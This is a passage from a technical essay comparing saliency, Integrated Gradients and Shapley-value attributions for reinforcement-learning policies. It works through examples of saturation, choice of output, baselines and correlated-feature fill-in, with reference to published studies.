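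Sundararajan and Najmi also show how to get from Shapley values to IG. They split each feature's move from baseline to state into many small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and calculate Shapley values for the steps. When the steps are taken in random order, the features advance at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line that IG follows. For a smooth function, the sum of each feature's step scores approaches its IG score as the steps shrink. Ordinary Shapley values therefore differ from IG in that they change each feature all at once rather than gradually.

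The axioms that they share, such as completeness and linearity, can't settle which is better. Sundararajan and Najmi identify one further axiom on each side:

- *Proportionality* favours IG. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. The braking unit's output depends only on c + s, so closeness at 1 must get twice the score of speed at 0.5.
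- *Demand monotonicity* favours the Shapley rule. If the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its score.

IG violates demand monotonicity for min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). If x₂ is 2 and x₁ rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the IG score of x₁ drops from 1.9 to 0, because x₂ has become the smaller input. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.95 to 1.

### Saturation

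Suppose a braking unit has output min(1, c + s) and is in the state (1, 1). The readings sum to 2, and the output is flat above 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises for the first half and is flat for the second, so each partial derivative averages 0.5 and IG gives (0.5, 0.5). The Shapley values are the same, because whichever reading is added first produces full braking and the other adds nothing.

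IG and the Shapley rule divide the credit between two readings, either of which can produce the full braking force of 1. If speed alone fell to zero, closeness would keep the force at 1, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that losing one reading would halve the force.

IG and the Shapley rule agree here only because the two readings are equal. In the state (1, 0.6), IG gives (0.625, 0.375) and the Shapley rule gives (0.7, 0.3).

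Even partial saturation can make saliency misleading as a measure of contribution. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. The slope can also be steep when the contribution is zero. For example, sin(πx), a variant of an example that Han and colleagues use, has a slope of about −3.14 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, IG and the Shapley value are both zero because the output is the same at x = 0 and x = 1.

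### Curved interactions and kinks

Curvature can make IG differ from Shapley values, as the function x²y shows. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Neither feature raises it alone, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). IG averages the gradients along the diagonal, where both features equal α. The gradients there are 2α² and α², so the IG scores are (2/3, 1/3). IG gives x more credit because the output is steeper in x than in y along this path. For x⁹y, the IG scores would be (0.9, 0.1), while the Shapley values would still be equal.

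Feng and colleagues give general formulas for this kind of interaction. Subtracting one from the other shows that, for x²y, the Shapley value of y exceeds its IG score by

(y − y′)(x − x′)² / 6

and the Shapley value of x falls short by the same amount. Halving both features' distances from the baseline divides this gap by eight. The scores themselves usually shrink more slowly than that, so the two methods tend to agree more closely when the baseline is near the state.

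Kinks matter more for ReLU networks, which have no smooth curvature. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that such a network divides the input space into convex regions and is linear within each. If all the corners of the box lie in one region, the whole box does too, because the region is convex. IG and SHAP then use the network only where it is linear, so their scores match.

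The original braking unit has two regions, separated by the line c + s = 1. With the state (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0.8, 0.2), the readings at the four corners of the box between them sum to 1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. None of these sums is below the threshold of 1, so the methods agree. With the baseline (0, 0), the box crosses the threshold and the methods differ.

IG and the Shapley rule can differ even when the diagonal stays in one region. Suppose the baseline is (0.3, 1), a fast car further from the obstacle. The readings sum to at least 1.3 everywhere on the diagonal, so IG gives the linear result, (0.7, −0.5). The Shapley rule also uses the corner that combines the baseline's closeness with the present speed, (0.3, 0.5). The readings there sum to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the Shapley rule gives (0.6, −0.4).

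Averaging over background data can make Shapley values nonlinear in the inputs within a region where the network is linear. If the background speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coalition value of closeness c alone is c²/2, because more of the filled-in speeds exceed the threshold as c increases.

The table collects the scores for these examples.

| Function | State | Baseline | Saliency | Gradient × (input − baseline) | IG | Shapley values |
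|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.1v (linear) | (0.2, 3) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| c × s (product) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| min(1, c + s) (saturated) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x²y (curved interaction) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.5, 0.5) |
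| max(0, c + s − 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| max(0, c + s − 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.333, 0.167) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| max(0, c + s − 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.7, −0.5) | (0.7, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.4) |

A policy with eight readings has 256 corners for each baseline, and deep ReLU networks often divide the input space into regions in complicated ways. The corners are therefore unlikely to all lie in the same region unless the baseline is close to the state.

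### Linear fits over different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues explain the differences more generally by showing that eight attribution methods, including saliency, IG and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear function to the network. The methods differ in how they measure error and in the set of altered states, called the neighbourhood, over which they make the fit. Han and colleagues' versions of the methods use a baseline of zero.

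- Saliency adds a vanishingly small amount of random noise to the state and matches the network's gradients.
- IG multiplies the whole state by a random number between 0 and 1 and also matches gradients.
- KernelSHAP sets randomly chosen features to zero and matches the network's outputs, using the Shapley weights.

GradientSHAP fits the same pattern, although it is not among the eight. Its neighbourhood consists of random points on the lines from many baselines to the state.

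A linear function that fits well over one neighbourhood can fit poorly over another. For the braking unit at (1, 0.5), the linear function with saliency's slopes is exact near that state, but it predicts a braking force of −1 on a clear road with a stationary car, where the true force is 0. IG's scores from (0, 0) correspond to a slope of one third for each reading. The scores add up to the whole change in force from the clear road, but the slopes predict that raising the speed by 0.1 adds only 0.033 to the force, when it adds 0.1.

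Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over all inputs. They prove this by building a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation fits worst, though an agent may never come near that input. For a linear network the smallest worst-case error is zero, so one explanation can fit everywhere. For other networks, the theorem implies that no method is best for every purpose, though one may still be best for a particular purpose.

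They also tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. IG and KernelSHAP did best when the features were set to zero, and saliency did best when random noise was added to them. The test thus favoured methods whose neighbourhood was similar to the one produced by the alteration.

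### What a disagreement can reveal

Given such differences, Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share a coalition value, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution (the rule for altering features). Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the user's choices. By this standard, we learn nothing about the model by comparing saliency with KernelSHAP, because the two methods compute different quantities and need not agree.

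Before reporting a disagreement, they recommend first confirming that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. They then recommend comparing the methods' coalition values and baselines, and measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after all of these checks. The checks are sensible and would catch many accidental differences.

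The principle is too strong, though, as a claim about what we can learn from disagreement. IG follows a path and KernelSHAP uses coalition values instead, so the two could never fully meet the standard, but we can still learn something definite when they disagree. With the same output and baseline, and with negligible numerical error, IG and Shapley values must agree if the network is additive or multilinear inside the box. If they differ, it is neither, and a ReLU network must have a kink somewhere in the box. For example, we can tell that the braking unit has a threshold because its two scores for closeness, 0.333 and 0.25, differ. If a feature has a saliency score near zero but a large IG score, the output is much flatter at the state than along the path from the baseline. Agreement doesn't rule out a kink, since IG and the Shapley rule agreed on min(1, c + s) at (1, 1) despite its kink.

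Sarpong and Commey accept that the right method depends on the question, but the principle doesn't tell the user which question matters when two methods answer different ones. Even an engineer who has chosen to ask why the car is braking now, rather than how sensitive the brakes are, must decide how to divide the credit between two readings that produce braking only in combination. The Shapley rule divides it equally, whereas IG, for this unit, divides it in proportion to how far each reading has moved from the baseline.

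## Does it matter which output of the policy is explained?

The braking unit has only one output to explain, but most policies have several. If an agent can go left or right, one analyst may explain the logit for left and another the probability of going left. They can use the same method, state and baseline and still disagree completely about which feature matters.

### Two logits, one probability

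Take a policy with two features, s and c, and these logits:

- left: 5s + c
- right: 5s − c

A softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials. Here the shared term 5s cancels, so the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + e^(−2c)), which depends only on c. But s dominates the left logit, and every method gives s most of the total attribution. The table shows the scores for (s, c) in the state (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0).

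| Explained output | Saliency | IG and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Left logit | (5, 1) | (5, 0.5) |
| Right logit | (5, −1) | (5, −0.5) |
| Probability of left | (0, 0.393) | (0, 0.231) |
| Log-probability of left | (0, 0.538) | (0, 0.380) |
| Left logit minus right logit | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

An analyst who looks only at the left logit can't see that s raises the right logit just as much. Taking absolute values makes this worse because unsigned saliency is (5, 1) for both logits. It doesn't show that c has opposite effects on them, which is the only reason the agent prefers left.

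Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general rule for classifiers. In terms of a policy's logits z and action probabilities π, it is

∂π(a)/∂xᵢ = π(a) × [∂z_a/∂xᵢ − Σ_b π(b) ∂z_b/∂xᵢ]

The bracket is the feature's effect on the action's own logit minus its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits. It is zero for a feature that moves every logit equally.

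Training does not determine this shared part. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function to all of a classifier's logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. PPO's policy loss likewise depends on the logits only through the action probabilities, so two training runs could produce agents that behave identically but have very different logit attributions.

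Lerma and Lucas conclude that IG must be applied to probabilities to remain independent of the network's internals. Strictly speaking, IG on a logit is also independent of them, since it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same logit. But two networks with different logits can have the same action probabilities. They are then the same policy, and an explanation of the agent's behaviour should not distinguish between them.

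The difference between two logits also avoids the problem, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Signed saliency, IG and Shapley values are all linear in the output, so an analyst who already has scores for both logits can subtract them: (5, 0.5) − (5, −0.5) = (0, 1). With more than two actions, the analyst has to decide which alternative to compare the chosen action with, and a feature that separates left from right may not separate left from staying put.

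Saliency ranks features the same way for an action's probability as for its log-probability, since the two gradients differ only by the factor π(a). IG and SHAP combine information from many states, where this factor varies, so their rankings can change. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a hidden layer. In their example image, the effect of switching to log-probabilities was barely visible in Grad-CAM's map but clear in the map from a variant that integrates gradients along a path.

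### Near-certain choices and full torques

Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradients shrink as the agent becomes certain. If c rises from 0.5 to 5, the agent goes left with probability 0.99995, and the saliency of c falls from 0.393 to 0.00009, even though c is the reason for the agent's certainty. The slope of the log-probability of left also falls to almost zero, but the log-probability of right, the rejected action, still has a slope of about −2 in c, and the slope of the logit difference remains 2.

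IG works better because the line from (0, 0) passes through states where the agent is undecided, so IG attributes nearly all of the 0.5 rise in probability to c. But if the agent already goes left with probability 0.999 at the baseline, any complete method has less than 0.001 to divide among the features.

For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest explaining logits with methods that suffer from vanishing gradients and probabilities with methods that integrate along a path. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, on image classifiers with planted triggers, integration-based methods did better on logits and the results for gradient-based methods fluctuated between the two outputs. For finding a trigger in an image, this measured result deserves more weight than the suggestion, which rests mostly on algebra. It doesn't settle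 which output to explain for a policy, where the usual question is why the agent preferred one action to another.

Continuous actions saturate too. Many policies compute an unbounded number u for each torque and squash it into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(u), whose slope is 1 − tanh²(u). The slope is 1 at u = 0 but only 0.01 at u = 3. Suppose u = 2x₁ + x₂, the state is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0):

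| Explained output | Saliency | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, before tanh | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| tanh(u), the torque | (0.020, 0.010) | (0.663, 0.332) | (0.599, 0.396) |

IG and the Shapley rule agree before the tanh, where the function is linear, and disagree after it. For a single state, saliency ranks the inputs the same way before and after, because the tanh shrinks both gradients by the same factor. Averaging saliency over many states can change the ranking, because states with nearly full torque then contribute almost nothing. The torque is the natural choice for explaining what the robot did, and the pre-tanh output u for explaining how strongly the network drove the torque towards its limit.

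If a stochastic policy adds noise to u before the tanh, the average torque is a third candidate for the output to explain. It lies closer to zero than the tanh of the average u, so "the mean action" is ambiguous unless the analyst says whether the averaging happens before or after the tanh.

### Q-values mix the situation with the choice

If 5s + c and 5s − c were the Q-values for left and right instead of logits, the shared term 5s would be meaningful, because it would predict the return the agent can expect whichever way it goes. The difference between the Q-values, 2c, would predict how much better left is. An attribution of the Q-value for left combines the two, so s would again get most of the credit, even though an agent that picks the higher Q-value goes left whenever c is positive.

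In trained agents the imbalance can be much larger. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A complete attribution of a Q-value divides the difference between its values at the input and at the baseline among the input features, and most of that difference probably reflects how good the two states are rather than how the actions compare.

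The dueling network separates the two parts. One stream of layers estimates the value of the state, another estimates the *advantage* of each action over the average action, and the network adds them to get the Q-values. Wang and colleagues made a saliency map for each stream on the driving game Enduro. The value stream was sensitive to the road, to the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream was sensitive to the image mainly when a car was immediately in front.

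*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) repeated the comparison on Seaquest. The value stream's gradients were somewhat stronger on the oxygen bar and the advantage stream's on the submarine, although both maps were very noisy. The agent had never learned to surface for air. A high score for the oxygen bar on a Q-value could therefore lead someone to think the agent manages its oxygen, when the network has only learned that a low bar predicts the end of the game.

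*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows the same problem in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the Q-values of all moves by about the same amount, so a map based on changes in the chosen move's Q-value marks the queen as important. The paper's method, SARFA, applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures how much removing a piece lowers the chosen move's probability. It also lowers a piece's score if removing that piece changes the relative values of the other moves.

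Forty chess players attempted fifteen puzzles. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 25% with maps of raw Q-value changes, which seem to have hindered them. SARFA changes both the explained output and the scoring formula, so the improvement can't be attributed to the softmax alone.

A softmax over Q-values also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 0.04, the better action gets a softmax share of 0.51. Multiplying every reward by 100 would leave the best action unchanged but raise its share to 0.98, close to saturation. The difference between the two Q-values also removes what they have in common, but rescaling the rewards only rescales its attribution scores.

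### Counterfactual Shapley values

Chen and colleagues argue that the attribution of one action's score can't explain why the agent chose that action over the others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison into the coalition value. For the best action a* and an alternative a, it is

v(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a)

where Q_C comes from an agent trained with only the features in C. They call the results *counterfactual Shapley values*. Another version uses the values of the states that the two actions lead to, and an averaged version compares the best action with all the alternatives.

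In one of their grid worlds, the best move is always to the right, which changes only the second coordinate. When scores are computed from the values of the next states, the corner state's two coordinates score 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the runner-up. The contrast between the two actions gives 0 and 2, because the first coordinate's equal scores cancel. Without the contrast, the first coordinate scores between 3.2 and 5.5 for the best action in every state, even though moving right doesn't change it.

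Because Shapley values are linear, each contrast equals the difference between the two actions' ordinary Shapley values. The contrasts show the relevant comparison directly, but they add no information if the scores for both actions are already available. The retraining is a more serious difference, because every subset of features needs its own agent. The scores then describe what those agents learned to do, which may not match how the original network would act with less information. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, which treats the actions in a sequence as the players and divides the final outcome among them.

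### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues organise these choices in a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). It has three targets, each with its own coalition value for a state s and a set C of known features:

- *Behaviour* is the probability of an action. The coalition value is the average of this probability over the states that match s on the features in C, weighted by how often the agent visits them. For a continuous action, the mean action replaces the probability.
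- *Outcome* is the expected return. The coalition value is the return from s if the agent acts on only the features in C whenever it is in s, using the averaged probabilities from the behaviour target, and sees everything elsewhere.
- *Prediction* is an estimate of the return, such as a network's value output. The coalition value is the average estimate over the matching states, again weighted by how often the agent visits them.

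The averages for behaviour and prediction use conditional fill-in. Beechey and colleagues prove that these averages approximate the full policy or estimate with the smallest mean squared error possible for any function that uses only the known features.

They extend the road-sign example to a trip with two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows both signs. Each action costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip with a return of −1. The scores for (direction, distance) are:

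| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Outcome | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Prediction | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Either reading identifies the junction, so the two always share the credit equally. At the first junction, the readings make no difference to the return, but they lower the predicted return from 8.5, the average of the two junctions, to 8. The sign there gets a positive, zero or negative score, depending on the target. At the second junction, a car without the sign would turn at random and its expected return would be 4 instead of 9, so the readings share the difference of 5.

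Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work on this basis, because much of it applied the SHAP package to a value function or a policy without saying what the scores were meant to explain. Scores for a value function explain a prediction and may have nothing to do with behaviour. In a grid world where the best move is north from every square, they found that one coordinate gets −0.5 for the Q-value of moving north, because it shows that the goal is further away than average. The agent would move north without knowing that coordinate. In noughts and crosses, prediction scores instead miss features that matter. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so every prediction score is zero, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. The outcome scores correctly single out the two marks that the player must block.

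Beechey and colleagues also object to treating a discrete action as a number. Averaging joystick moves 0 and 8 gives 4, the label of an unrelated move. Explaining the action probabilities avoids this, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) does this for policies with many actions. This objection and their first are sound. Their third, that SHAP's marginal fill-in creates impossible states, is more a matter of choice, since conditional fill-in can credit a feature that the network ignores. They allow either method.

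SVERL's outcome scores come closest to what people who deploy agents want to know, but they remove information in one state only. A walking robot that misreads a joint angle for a single time step may recover at the next, so a reading that it needs throughout the walk could score close to zero at every step. Hiding the reading for a whole episode is a different test. The exact calculation also takes so much computation that Beechey and colleagues describe 4 × 4 Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states, as near the feasible limit. They give no worked example for continuous actions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops estimates that need less computation.

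### Several action dimensions

Explaining each torque separately gives 216 scores at every time step in version 4 of Ant. Most people want a single ranking of the features, and how they combine the scores can change which feature comes first.

Adding an input's signed scores across the torques gives its attribution for their sum, by linearity. This total is rarely of interest, since a sensor reading that pushes one leg forward and another back can get a total of zero. For a softmax policy, an input's scores across the action probabilities always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of each effect.

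Normalising the scores for each torque before averaging them can change which reading ranks higher. Suppose two readings score (0.6, 0.2) for one torque and (0.01, 0.09) for another that barely changes. The average scores are (0.305, 0.145), so the first reading ranks higher. If the analyst first rescales the scores for each torque to sum to 1, they become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9), which average to (0.425, 0.575), and the second reading ranks higher. Rescaling makes sense if both torques matter equally to the task even though their sizes differ. Otherwise it inflates the scores for an output that hardly changes. Rescaled scores are also no longer in units of torque, so it helps to publish the separate scores for each torque too.

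Beylier and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined outputs inside the network instead. Their agents controlled a simulated human body through 26 tanh outputs, one per muscle, where zero meant no change in activation. The researchers traced the outputs back to a shared hidden layer, selected the neurons that contributed most, and traced those back to the inputs. For comparison, they computed ordinary gradients of the hidden layer, which do not depend on how the outputs use each neuron. Because the same layer feeds the network's value estimate, a feature could score highly on these gradients without affecting any muscle.

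Averaging over time needs the same care as averaging over torques. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores average exactly zero over all the states the agent visits, because each score measures a departure from the average behaviour. Summaries therefore usually average absolute values, as *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) does for agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. One agent in that study took the same action throughout the recorded games, and all its SHAP scores were negligible because its output hardly ever departed from the average.

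## How do the baseline and random sampling change the answer?

After choosing an output to explain, an analyst still has to choose what baseline to compare the state with and how many network passes to use for the estimate. Either choice can change which feature ranks first, even if the network, the state and the method stay the same.

The choice of baseline changes SHAP values even for a model that only adds up its four inputs. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes an open-source explanation library, computes SHAP values for such a model twice. With a single background state of four zeros, each feature's score is its own value. With 100 random background points between 0 and 10, each feature's score is its value minus its average over those points, which is about 5. A feature equal to 3 would score 3 against the zeros and about −2 against the random points, and both scores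 are correct because they compare the feature with different baselines.

### What a baseline means for a policy

Zero is a common default baseline. According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, for example, the library's version of IG for hidden neurons uses a tensor of zeros if the user supplies no baseline. However, a policy processes zero as a measurement, not as missing information. Beechey and colleagues make the same point about any fixed placeholder, which an agent will not have learned to treat as a sign of a missing feature unless training included it.

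The meaning of a zero baseline depends on the sensor. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, applied IG with a zero baseline to policies for a simulated four-legged robot with 64 sensor readings. Zero is a normal velocity for a joint, but the gravity vector can never be zero, because it gives the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body as three numbers and always has a length of 1. An upright robot is therefore as far from this baseline as one lying on its back. The gravity vector ranked among the four most important kinds of reading, and part of its score may come from that constant distance. If the baseline were an upright pose, the gravity vector's score would be zero whenever the robot was upright and would otherwise reflect how far the robot had tilted.

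The mean state can be just as unrealistic, even though it is an average of the agent's own experience. A trotting robot alternates its legs, so its average pose may be one it never adopts. Yu and colleagues gave their trotting policies a clock signal, the sine and cosine of the gait's current phase. These two values always lie on a circle of radius 1, but their average over a full cycle is the centre, (0, 0).

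For agents that play from the screen, the usual baselines are a black frame and a blurred one. Black is still common for image models. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses it for IG with 50 to 300 steps. In a game with a black background, a black frame is a meaningful comparison because it is close to a screen with no objects on it. Blurring erases a ball a few pixels wide but hardly changes the middle of a large patch of one colour, so it favours small objects and edges. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a local version, blurring a small area around each pixel in turn and measuring the effect on the network.

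If the baseline is a set of states the agent has visited, each state is at least possible, and the scores explain why the agent's action differs from its average action. Engelhardt and colleagues describe their SHAP scores this way. The average depends on the agent, though. For a robot that always runs fast, a high speed is normal and may score close to zero, even if the policy uses the speed at every step.

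An analyst can also use a single contrast state as the baseline, such as the state a moment earlier or a similar one in which the agent acted differently. If the car in the braking example was already at the obstacle a moment earlier but moving at 0.2, the baseline is (1, 0.2), where the braking force is 0.2, and the scores explain the 0.3 increase in force since then. The table shows the scores for closeness and speed in the state (1, 0.5).

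| Comparison | IG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, clear road: (0, 0) | (0.333, 0.167) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Slow car near the obstacle: (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Average of the scores for these two baselines | (0.267, 0.233) | (0.225, 0.275) |
| Mean of the two baselines: (0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| A moment earlier: (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |

Averaging the scores over two baselines is not the same as using the average baseline, which here is (0.4, 0.1). Its readings sum to 0.5, so the line to the state crosses the braking threshold halfway and IG's average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying by the differences of 0.6 and 0.4 gives (0.3, 0.2). For SHAP, closeness adds 0.1 if it comes first, because f(1, 0.1) = 0.1, and 0.5 if it comes second. Speed adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second. The averages are also (0.3, 0.2), so IG and SHAP now agree.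 However, SHAP now ranks closeness above speed, the reverse of its ranking with both background states. An analyst who replaces the background data with their mean to save time can therefore change the conclusion.

### Why some features score zero

Closeness scores zero in the last row of the table because it equals 1 in both the state and the baseline. IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline, which is zero for closeness, so the gradient doesn't affect its score. SHAP also gives zero because replacing closeness with its baseline value leaves it at 1. Every coalition therefore has the same value with or without it.

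Zero is the right score for closeness if the question is what changed since a moment ago. But the unit does respond to closeness, since it would not brake at all at this speed on a clear road. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is a vector of zeros. IG then gives blood sugar no importance in a prediction of high risk, although a level of zero would be fatal.

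Varied background data reduce this problem. Suppose a torque equals the square of a joint's angle, and the angle is now 0. If two background states have angles of −1 and 1, their mean is 0, so a mean baseline gives the angle a score of 0. KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP give it a score of −1 when they use both states separately, because the torque is 0 now and 1 in both background states.

The baseline needs particular care when features are usually zero, because a zero baseline gives every zero value a score of zero. About 87% of the feature values in Xie and Al-Moubayed's film-review study were zero. They used the mean of 100 training examples as the baseline instead, so that a feature could also get a score for being absent.

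### The search for a best baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on an image classifier in 2020 but did not name a best one. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-ranked ones with average or blurred values, and measured how far the score for the true class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. A blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test itself used blurring. When they replaced a whole box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise.

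A more recent test suggests that the best baseline depends on the method as well as the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the faithfulness of attributions for 500 ImageNet images, where higher scores are better. IG scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. Guided IG, which follows an adaptive path instead of a straight line, did best with the average colour. The paper's own method, which follows a different path again, did best with the black image. Switching from the black image to the blurred copy almost doubled IG's score, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method. However, the ranking could change if the test replaced pixels in a different way.

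Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose that the baseline for a classifier should lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes. They warn that if the baseline is far from the data, the distance dominates the scores, which then look similar for inputs from different classes. The rule extends naturally to an agent with two actions, whose boundary consists of the states where both actions are equally likely. A policy that outputs a continuous torque has no such boundary. Where a boundary does exist, it usually contains many states, so the proposed algorithm still has to select one for each input. The braking unit has a similar problem, because its output is zero at both (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), but IG ranks the features differently depending on which point is the baseline. So far,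 tests of the rule cover only small synthetic problems.

The baseline matters less in some settings. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies IG to the hidden layers of image classifiers to score whole concepts, such as stripes, and the scores and rankings changed little between zero, average and random baselines. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) also reports robust results using zero or average values for the internal units of a language-model policy. Both studies score hidden components rather than sensor readings, and zero is often a normal value for a hidden unit, so they are poor evidence that zero is a safe baseline for a robot's joint angles.

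*FRInGe* (2026) reviews ways to make IG depend less on a single baseline, such as averaging over a distribution or weighting several candidates, but someone still has to choose the distribution. It seems better to choose the baseline to suit the question. Visited states are a good comparison for explaining why a robot is bending its knee more than usual, while the earlier state is better for explaining why it is bending its knee now when it didn't a moment ago.

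### Filling in correlated readings

KernelSHAP can test the network on impossible states even when every background state is realistic. Marginal fill-in combines some readings from the present state with others from the background, whether or not they are compatible. The 64 readings of Yu and colleagues' robot include the joint angles and the positions of the feet relative to the body, which the angles determine. If KernelSHAP keeps the angles and takes the foot positions from another moment, the network receives a state in which the feet are not at the ends of the legs. Conditional fill-in would use only foot positions that match the known angles.

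The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score. Suppose a car spends half its time on a clear road at a speed of 0.8 and half at an obstacle at a speed of 0.5. Its two states, written as (closeness, speed), are (0, 0.8) and (1, 0.5). The braking unit outputs 0 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, so its average output is 0.25. To explain the second state, any complete method must divide the remaining 0.25 between closeness and speed.

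With marginal fill-in, a car known to be at the obstacle is equally likely to have a speed of 0.8 or 0.5, so the coalition value of closeness is (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The coalition value of speed is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. With conditional fill-in, either reading alone identifies the second state, so both coalition values are 0.5.

A third option is *causal SHAP*, in which setting a feature changes only the features it causes. If the obstacle makes the car slow down, setting closeness to 1 also brings the speed to 0.5, but setting the speed to 0.5 does not change closeness. If the analyst reverses the assumed cause and effect, the scores change again.

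| Fill-in | Value of closeness alone | Value of speed alone | SHAP values (closeness, speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.325, −0.075) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.125, 0.125) |
| Causal, closeness affects speed | 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) |
| Causal, speed affects closeness | 0.65 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.05) |

Speed's score is negative with marginal fill-in because the unit would brake harder at 0.8 than at 0.5. The score is positive with conditional fill-in because a lower speed suggests an obstacle ahead. In the first causal version, it is exactly zero because the obstacle causes the lower speed.

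Marginal fill-in is better for finding out which inputs the network uses, because it never assigns credit to a feature the network doesn't use. But it relies on outputs in states like (1, 0.8), which this car never visits. The braking formula gives a sensible answer there, but a deep policy may not, because its training didn't cover such states.

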